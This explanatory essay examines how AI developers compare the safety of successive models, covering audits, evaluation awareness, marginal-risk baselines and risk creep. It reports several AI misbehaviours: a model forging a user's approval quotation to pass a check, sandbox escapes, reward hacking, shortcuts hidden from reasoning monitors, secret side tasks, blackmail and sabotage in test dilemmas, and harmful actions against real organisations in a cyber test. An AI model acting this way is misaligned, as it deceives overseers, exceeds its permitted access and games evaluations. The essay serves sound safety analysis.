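The audit provides the best comparison. Anthropic gives the same number of sessions for every model and names one judge, which implies that it reran the older models instead of reusing their old scores. The sessions still differ, because the investigator reacts to what each model does. Mythos 5 was also both the judge and one of the models compared, so any leniency towards its own style could distort the result. The audit tested the Mythos version, so it doesn't measure how Fable behaves with its additional safeguards.

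Even a careful comparison can be wrong because of a bug in an evaluation. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to check a draft of the alignment chapter against the company's internal discussions. According to the resulting review, staff had corrected one comparison after finding such a bug.

The claim about cheating concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Cheating here means getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. During training, Mythos 5.1 cheated and got the reward in about 0.06% of its attempts at a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models, a reduction of 50% to 86% depending on the earlier model.

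Opus 4.8 judged all the records, but they came from each model's own training, and every model trained on a different mix of tasks. The rates also include early stages of training, so they don't directly describe the finished model. Attempts to cheat fell less than successful cheating did. On tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the judge found attempts in 20% to 28% of cases. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate, but it was at most about 29% below any other model's. The tasks may have become harder to cheat on, which would explain part of the larger fall in successful cheating.

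The third claim rests on Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a restriction to finish what a user had asked for. In one case, a check required the user's approval, and the model passed it by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic thinks such behaviour was probably rarer than with Mythos 5. This evidence is more realistic than the audit because it comes from real work, but that work may have changed between the two models. Anthropic had also changed its safeguards and its instructions to subagents (copies of a model that handle parts of a task), and it acknowledges that these changes could explain another apparent difference between the models.

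A small change in the test setting can make it impossible to compare models. An outside partner ran the 5.1 model in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in the set-up to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Opus 5 had no such incident, but the partner tested it only after repairing the flaw, so nobody knows whether it would have used the flaw too.

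### Tests at their limits and tests that change

A test can't rank models if they all get nearly the same score. Anthropic checked how often models used or searched for passwords and other credentials that they shouldn't have had. On a fixed set of older training tasks, every model did so less than 0.01% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never did. On its full training mix, which included newer tasks, Mythos 5.1 did so 0.43% of the time. The older tasks hardly ever provoked the behaviour in any model, so its score on them didn't show that Mythos 5.1 would avoid the behaviour elsewhere.

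Scores can also get stuck at 100%. When Anthropic gave its models tasks on a computer that showed a login screen, without giving them a password, all of its current models tried to guess one in 100% of trials. A developer could halve the number of guesses in each trial without changing the score. To learn more, Anthropic had to count more serious actions separately. Mythos 5.1 took such actions in about 20% of trials.

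The usual remedy is to write new tests, but their scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, describes an earlier version of the audit with 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, roughly half as many as in September. By September, Anthropic had added scenarios in which a model could complete its task only by breaking out of its sandbox. The same average score in both versions wouldn't mean that a model behaved equally well in both. The developer has to run the old model on the new scenarios to find out.

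Judges change as well, since developers tend to use a recent model as the judge. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 times per 1,000 sessions and the judge catches 60% of the cases. Its successor misbehaves 8 times, and a better judge catches 90%. The published rates would be 6 and 7.2 per 1,000, so a model that was 20% safer would appear 20% more harmful. Regrading the old model's saved transcripts with the new judge would fix this without rerunning the old model.

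Testing with weak models causes the opposite error. Anthropic had used older models to search its computer-use training tasks for loopholes, but they missed some because they weren't capable enough. When staff examined every task during the training of Mythos 5.1, they judged that around half encouraged cheating or made it possible.

### Versions that change or disappear

The same model name can refer to versions that behave differently. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions, and the June version answered 5%. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions. Anyone claiming in July 2023 that a new model was safer than GPT-4 would have had to specify the version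 they were comparing it with.

Developers now often give versions dates or numbers, but the product around a model can still change its behaviour. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better. In June it had updated those instructions to deal with most of the weaknesses its safety tests found in Mythos 5. The same model can therefore behave differently on the website and in another company's app.

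A fair comparison tests both models with the same kind of safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, but Anthropic had left out the additional safeguards it uses in production. The result is informative about the model alone, so comparing it with an older model's results with the safeguards on would be misleading.

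Outsiders can no longer repeat a comparison with an old model once its developer withdraws it, and sometimes they never could because access was restricted. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected customers, so few people outside the company could test the claim that it was the best-aligned Claude model. Independent reviewers can still study developers' documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed the transparency and verifiability of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without evaluating the models.

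### Training that improves the test score

Even if the old and new models take the same test under the same conditions, the developer may have trained the new one on material very similar to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can distort a comparison.

Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas. It had a goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers, at Anthropic, then trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

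| Additional training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The AI turned down the unethical option in every example in the second row, yet training on these examples removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Training on examples in which it also gave good reasons worked far better.

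Going from 22% to 1% is a 95% reduction. But the models trained on similar dilemmas showed no corresponding improvement on a broader audit that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained on giving advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, though its training examples looked much less like the test. In those examples, a human faces the dilemma and the AI only has to respond thoughtfully.

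Two models with the same score on the dilemmas behaved differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train directly on cases that resemble the test, because this makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

The same thing happened in models that Anthropic released. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones it trained on the artificial dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Anyone who had compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 on blackmail alone would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

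The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, so the effect may differ in the largest ones. Kutasov and colleagues also warn against reading too much into Opus 4.5's 0% score on these dilemmas, since it covers only the situations tested.

Anthropic tries to prevent this problem by keeping its audit and its monitoring out of training. If they reveal a fault, staff build a small separate test for it and write training examples that resemble neither that test nor the material that revealed the fault. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because the audit still influences which faults Anthropic works on. Over many releases, the models may improve most on what the audit can detect.

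### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. The method works only as long as models that cheat also write about it.

Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of every 100 tasks, getting credit without doing the task properly, and mentions 20 of those shortcuts in its reasoning. The developer then trains a new version with a penalty for any shortcut that appears in the reasoning. If the new version still takes 30 shortcuts but mentions only 8, it has learned to leave them out of its reasoning instead of avoiding them.

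A developer that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would record a 60% improvement where there was none. The true rates *a* and *b* in the earlier formula for the recorded ratio, (k₁a)/(k₂b), are equal here. Using the same monitor for both models doesn't help, because it catches 27% of the new model's shortcuts and 67% of the old one's.

An accident at Anthropic may have had a milder effect of this kind. In about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error let the software that assigned rewards see the model's reasoning. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed how the models reason, but it found that Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task while writing long reasoning, without a monitor noticing, in about 3.8% of cases, compared with roughly none for earlier models. That is still rare,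 but even a small increase in undetected behaviour could cancel out a slight improvement in the behaviour that monitors detect.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because something suggests that it is being tested. Recent results suggest that old and new models don't do this equally, so the effect may not cancel out when the models are compared.

When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it inspected the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the results: a judge concluded that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

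*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), gives a rough estimate for a single test. Peralice gave two models a task that was easy to cheat on. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Reduction from 5.1 to 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
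| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | 87% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the extra sentence in the prompt, so the newer model is better on this task. But that sentence more than doubled the improvement. A developer whose prompts contained a less obvious clue might publish an improvement close to 87% while users got one close to 40%.

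The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, chosen because the added sentence was a strong hint, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. In a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In some of its solutions, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. The grader was right to flag these, though peralice suspected a grading error until inspecting them more closely.

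Anthropic tested the effect more directly in Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests a modest bias for that model, but Anthropic didn't use the technique in its most realistic test settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

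### Fewer failures per task, more harm in total

Suppose that none of these problems applies and the new model really does fail less often. The total harm, H, also depends on how much people use it and how bad each failure is:

H = N × a × s

where *N* is the number of tasks, *a* the failure rate per task and *s* the average harm per failure. If the rate halves while use grows fivefold, total harm rises to 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times its old level. If each failure also does twice as much damage, total harm is five times as high. With five times the use and no change in severity, the failure rate would have to fall by 80% just to keep total harm where it was.

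Anthropic described this situation when it released Mythos Preview in April. It called the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by leading them on harder and more remote climbs. Because Mythos Preview was more capable and reliable, Anthropic's staff used it more widely, gave it more access and checked on it less often. In the formula, *a* fell while *N* and *s* rose. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

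The description "best-aligned" also left out some exceptions. An early version was much more aggressive than its predecessors in a business simulation where it was told to maximise profit. Another outside tester had an early version continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic considered neither scenario directly relevant to the dangers it was assessing, and it improved the model's training before the final version.

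A later test of Mythos 5 showed how the severity of failures can matter more than their rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had turned on internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A failure rate would count each of those runs the same as a run in which the model broke a rule inside the simulation. A weaker model might have made the same attempts without managing to affect anyone.

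The newest model could increase both use and severity. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the 5.2 models also cost less than the 5.1 models and produce text up to 30% faster. People usually use something more when it is better and cheaper, but these facts don't show that total harm has risen.

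In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was better aligned than Mythos 5, but it also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. When Anthropic released the 5.2 models in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that "low" was still right. But Mowshowitz (2026) also argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on each new model and then chooses its risk category largely by impression. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

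## Risk compared with what is already available

A new model can behave better than the last one and still help someone do serious damage. To assess that danger, AI companies estimate how much the model adds to the help people can already get elsewhere. They call this the model's marginal risk, and it depends on what they count as already available.

### Before AI or after it

Companies can choose a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen distinguish the two in their 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

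Suppose that 5% of novices can complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2023, and that companies release a model only if it adds no more than 3 percentage points. Five models then come out in turn:

| Model | Novices who succeed | Points added to the latest baseline | Points added to the 2023 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 9% | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 11% | 2 | 6 |
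| Fourth | 13% | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 15% | 2 | 10 |

All five models pass against the post-AI baseline, but only the first passes against the pre-AI baseline. By the fifth model, three times as many novices succeed as in 2023.

Both columns are correct. The post-AI column shows what would change if a company released one more model today, which is reasonable for that company to consider. The pre-AI column shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world, which matters more to a government deciding whether to regulate the industry. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

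Using a post-AI baseline also means deciding whose models to include. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the baseline should cover a company's own models or only its competitors'. If a company's own models count, it could release all five models in the table, and each release would raise the baseline for the next. The same paper warned about counting models that competitors will probably release in future, because each company might then act recklessly on the assumption that the others will. It also recommended stating the added risk as an amount instead of a percentage, since a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

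Companies can fix the baseline to a date, and two of them partly do. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a model reaches the second of three risk tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. A footnote defines the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two dates, so OpenAI's baseline includes no modern chatbot, while Anthropic's includes GPT-4.

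OpenAI's lowest tier doesn't specify a date for its baseline. It covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and search engines now include AI. A model could therefore add little to today's search engines but a great deal to the tools of 2021, and so fit the descriptions of both the lowest tier and the tier with a 2021 baseline.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also contains a pre-AI baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to claim the exclusion, but not a competitor's chatbot. This baseline still moves, because people keep publishing, and some of what they publish comes from chatbots. The wording doesn't make clear whether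 a web page written by a chatbot counts as a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to a model that carried out a cyberattack itself.

### What "internet only" means in a trial

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to give some people AI, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. Two trials from early 2026 did this with novices in biology.

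*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. That is about four people against five, too few to rule out that AI substantially helps or hinders. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

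The other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used eight sets of written questions and computer tasks. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Both trials compared AI with the internet, yet one found a large effect and the other no clear effect, most likely because they measured different things. Chatbots are best at work like answering hard questions on a screen, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. A company that cited only one of these trials could make its marginal risk look large or negligible, depending on which it chose.

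The rules for the control group matter too. In the laboratory trial, participants could read discussion forums but could not open accounts or post questions. The AI group could ask a chatbot instead. Outside the trial, a novice without AI could ask strangers for help, so this rule probably makes AI look somewhat more useful than it would be in practice.

A harder problem is that ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with a search engine that has no AI, 16% with one that shows AI answers, and 20% with a full chatbot. Researchers will find that the chatbot doubles the success rate if they block the AI answers, but raises it by only a quarter if they allow them. If search engines then improve until 19% succeed, the chatbot will add only one percentage point, even though 20% of novices still succeed with it, twice the rate without AI.

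Blocking AI answers only approximates a pre-AI baseline, because participants can still land on pages that people wrote with AI and may have learned things from chatbots before the trial began. To test a model against OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, researchers would ideally use an archive of the web from that year and participants with little experience of AI, who are becoming harder to find. Allowing AI answers gives a post-AI baseline, which changes whenever a search company updates its product. A trial with three groups (no AI, search with AI answers, and a chatbot) could measure both kinds of marginal risk at once, but it would need more participants.

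### What company policies allow

Some companies go further and compare their safeguards with those of competitors. Williams and colleagues reviewed the safety policies that thirteen AI companies had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of a model relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Provision in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
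| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weights models |
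| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow each company to relax its protections after a competitor's release. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead consider existing tools when deciding whether a model is dangerous, though Amazon's wording may not cover competitors' models.

If two companies release equally capable models and either is enough for an attack, neither model is critical under Meta's test, because the attack could still happen with the other. Yet the attack would be impossible if neither model existed. Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill without it, but courts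 in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

The three companies with explicit provisions have since revised their policies or begun to.

Anthropic has changed its position most. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version contained the broader provision in the table. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. It explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

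Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and must acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If it thinks the industry's risk is high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison influenced its decision. When this argument plays a major role, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic can still argue from marginal risk, but the new rules make the argument more visible and harder to use.

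Reactions were mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

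The competitor clause that Williams and colleagues quote from Google's September 2025 policy concerns security against theft. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, Google also considers competitors when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk of misuse if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Its corresponding list for models that can automate AI research, where it also worries about loss of control, does not mention competitors' safeguards but still allows comparisons of security.

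The provision in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It was revising the framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach its highest threshold for cyber risk. A revision prompted by such a model is a good time to decide whether to keep the provision on competitors.

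### The argument, premise by premise

The case for relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor runs as follows:

1. Another company offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to misuse AI know about that model and can switch to it.
3. The two models are no more dangerous together than one of them alone.
4. Relaxing the safeguards on the second model therefore adds little risk.

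The conclusion follows if the premises are true, at least for misuse. The argument is strongest for security against theft when the comparable model has open weights, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this comparison for security but is less clear about other safeguards.

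The first premise is hard to establish because companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Assessing a competitor's model is harder still. Public descriptions may be incomplete or exaggerated, and different companies use different tests. Outsiders also can't see all of a competitor's safeguards, because the company may keep some secret to stop attackers getting round them.

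The more competitors a company has, the more likely it is to conclude wrongly that at least one of them offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Suppose it has five competitors, none of which offers such a model, and a 10% chance of misjudging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and one mistake is enough to justify relaxing its safeguards. Commercial pressure probably makes this error more common than the opposite one. Companies could make fewer of these mistakes by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

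The effect of the second premise is easy to calculate. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a company's model, and its safeguards stop 900 of them. If a share *q* of those 900 then get the same help from a competitor's model, removing the safeguards adds

900 × (1 − q)

successful attempts. If 95% would have switched anyway, removing them adds 45 to an existing 955. If only half would have switched, it adds 450 to an existing 550.

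Nobody knows *q*, but there are reasons to think it is well below 1. Some people won't know that a more permissive model exists, and others will stay with a famous model even though a lesser-known one would help them more. Running an open-weights model can also require hardware and technical skill that using a website doesn't. Novices probably find switching hardest, and they are also the people safeguards are most likely to stop.

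The third premise fails when the models have different strengths. Suppose an attacker must succeed at two stages. With one model, the attacker has a 90% chance at the first stage and a 20% chance at the second, and with the other model these chances are reversed. The attacker has an 18% chance of overall success with either model alone, but an 81% chance with both. If the competitor's model is already unprotected, relaxing the safeguards on the other model therefore raises the risk from 18% to 81%, even though the two models are equally dangerous on their own.

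The argument also depends on the comparable model staying available. Nobody can recall an open-weights model once people have downloaded it, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it at any time. A second company that had relaxed its protections to match that model would then be relying on a baseline that no longer exists. The first company may even be looking at the second company's model when it decides whether to strengthen its own safeguards.

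### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is much weaker for unintended harm. A person who gets dangerous health advice from a chatbot hasn't searched for the one with the weakest safeguards, so better safeguards won't drive them to another model. The harm grows with the number of people who use a model with weak safeguards.

OpenAI's provision also needs the most care here. Williams and colleagues quote its conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other model exists without comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

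Suppose a large company has 500 million users and its model causes one serious accident a year per million users. A small competitor has 10 million users and a rate of five per million. Together the two models cause 550 accidents a year, 500 of them from the large company's model. If the large company relaxes its safeguards until its rate rises to 4.9 per million, it is still more protective than its competitor, but total accidents rise to 2,500 a year. The requirement to be more protective doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on accident rates, not on how many people use each model. The condition about overall risk would prevent it if OpenAI counted such accidents as severe harm and calculated the total correctly.

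For misuse, the requirement to stay ahead prevents two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to be more protective than the other. But the condition in the quoted passage sets no minimum margin. A company whose safeguards stop 95% of attempts could weaken them until they stop only 41% if a competitor's stop 40%. The least careful developer still sets the baseline, so if a third company with no such rule then stops only 10%, the permitted minimum for the others falls to just above 10%.

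Relative safety claims are even harder to justify for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control with catastrophic results, and a second has the same chance independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1.99%. The second model adds almost its full 1%, so a competitor's risky model doesn't excuse releasing it. Williams and colleagues add that two escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code, in which case the second model would add more than its own risk.

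The calculation changes if the dangers are linked. Two models trained in nearly the same way may fail for the same reason and in the same circumstances. If a new model fails only when an existing one does, it adds little to the chance of a catastrophe. But a company that relied on this argument would have to show that the models share their faults, which would be strong evidence that its own model was dangerous.

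### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects the whole approach, arguing that marginal risk has become an official-sounding way to justify risks that would otherwise be plainly unacceptable. If a biology laboratory had such poor security that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding another laboratory just as careless wouldn't make that risk acceptable. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

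The laboratory example is a weaker objection to marginal risk than it looks. Two independent risks of 1% combine to 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, and anyone who calculated marginal risk honestly would reject it. The example does show that people can misuse the idea by treating "someone else is doing it too" as if it meant "my contribution is small".

Krueger also objected on practical grounds that, with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still unacceptable.

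A reader replied that one developer's share could be far smaller. In the reader's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI decides humanity's fate, with a 90% chance of disaster. For *n* developers, the probability of disaster is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Probability of disaster | Points added by the last developer |
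|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 |

With three developers, each can truthfully say that withdrawing would reduce the risk by only 2.9 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. Krueger accepted the correction and noted that the original estimate works better when each developer's risk is small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, each accounts for almost exactly a third of the total risk.

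The correction strengthens Krueger's main objection. The three companies' marginal risks add up to 8.6 points, while the actual risk is 89.3%. The remaining 80.7 points don't appear in any company's marginal risk because no company could remove them by stopping alone, though all three could by stopping together. Marginal-risk analysis leaves out that possibility because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed.

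Another reply was that developers don't really defend their work this way, but go ahead because they believe their participation makes a good outcome more likely. Krueger answered that the criticism was of the concept's use in official policy, whatever individuals believe. Anthropic's policy sets out when the company may argue from marginal risk, and it also makes a claim about benefits, that a developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. The claim about benefits needs its own evidence, because a small marginal risk doesn't show that a developer is doing any good.

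Krueger also suggested that if a project is dangerous enough, even its own developer should prefer that nobody builds it. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperation is worthwhile only for those who trust the others to join in, so credible promises can be enough to solve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement even if the others keep it, so penalties are usually needed.

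Anthropic has made promises of this kind for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as necessary until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it does. Under these promises, competitors are a reason to raise safeguards instead of lowering them. But the second promise applies only if every relevant competitor meets that standard, so a single careless company would release Anthropic from it.

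## Small permitted increases that add up

Safety rules that compare a new system with an old one usually permit a small increase in risk, because no measurement is exact and a new system may be worth having even if it is slightly riskier. If a company compares each release only with the last one, these permitted increases add up, as in the earlier example of five models that each raised novices' success rate by 2 percentage points.

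### Ten per cent at a time

If model C is no riskier than model B, and B is no riskier than model A, then C is no riskier than A. This stops being true once "no riskier" means "at most 10% riskier", because C may then be 21% riskier than A. If each release may be riskier than the last by a fraction *m*, the risk after *n* releases can reach

rₙ = r₀ × (1 + m)ⁿ

where r₀ is the risk at the start. The table shows the highest permitted risk as a multiple of r₀:

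| Permitted increase per release | After 4 releases | After 8 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| 5% | 1.22 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 2.14 | 6.73 |

If each release may be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the eighth may be up to 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times as risky as the starting model. Anthropic released at least six models in 2026, and at that pace eight releases take about 16 months. To keep the total increase over eight releases to 10%, a regulator would have to limit each increase to about 1.2%, which is too small for most safety tests to detect.

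### What a noisy test lets through

A release rule can permit a large increase in misbehaviour even if it specifies no tolerance. Suppose a developer releases a new model whenever a test finds no statistically significant increase in misbehaviour, and runs 2,000 sessions with each model. If the old model misbehaves in 1% of sessions, or about 20, the new one would have to misbehave in about 35 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

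If every release is really 10% worse than the last, the test has only about a 5% chance of detecting the change each time. The probability that all eight releases pass is about 63%. If the developer instead compared the eighth model directly with the original, using the same number of sessions, it would detect the doubling about four times in five.

The developer treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none, a mistake that *Making 'null effects' informative* describes as common among researchers. The remedy is to require evidence that any increase is smaller than a stated margin, which takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of showing that an equally safe model is at most 10% worse, the developer in this example would need about 170,000 sessions per model, roughly forty times as many as Anthropic used in its September audit. Running both models on the same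 scenarios would reduce that number.

Risk rises steadily over many releases only if something pushes it upward, such as pressure to make models cheaper or less likely to refuse requests. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each release is equally likely to raise or lower risk by 10%, the risk after eight releases will typically be within a factor of about 1.3 of where it started. In that case even a weak test helps a little, because it stops slightly more of the bad releases than the good ones.

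Repeated attempts can also make it more likely that a worse model is accepted. Suppose the developer adopts a stricter rule, that a new model must score at least as well as the old one. A model that is 10% worse will still pass about 40% of the time by luck. If the developer tries five such versions and retests the old model each time, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%.

The difference between random and consistent errors also matters when someone multiplies published comparisons to compare the newest model with the first. If each of eight ratios has an independent random error of about 5%, the product will typically be off by about 14%. If all eight are 5% too low, for instance because each new judge is slightly more lenient than the last, the newest model's risk relative to the first will be about 51% higher than the product.

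### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this kind of slide biocreep. It can arise because researchers generally consider it unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists, so they test a new drug against the existing one. The new drug may be safer or easier to take, which can justify a slightly smaller benefit. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug's benefit falls short of the existing drug's by no more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) points out that the margin must not exceed the existing drug's benefit over a placebo, or a drug that does nothing could pass.

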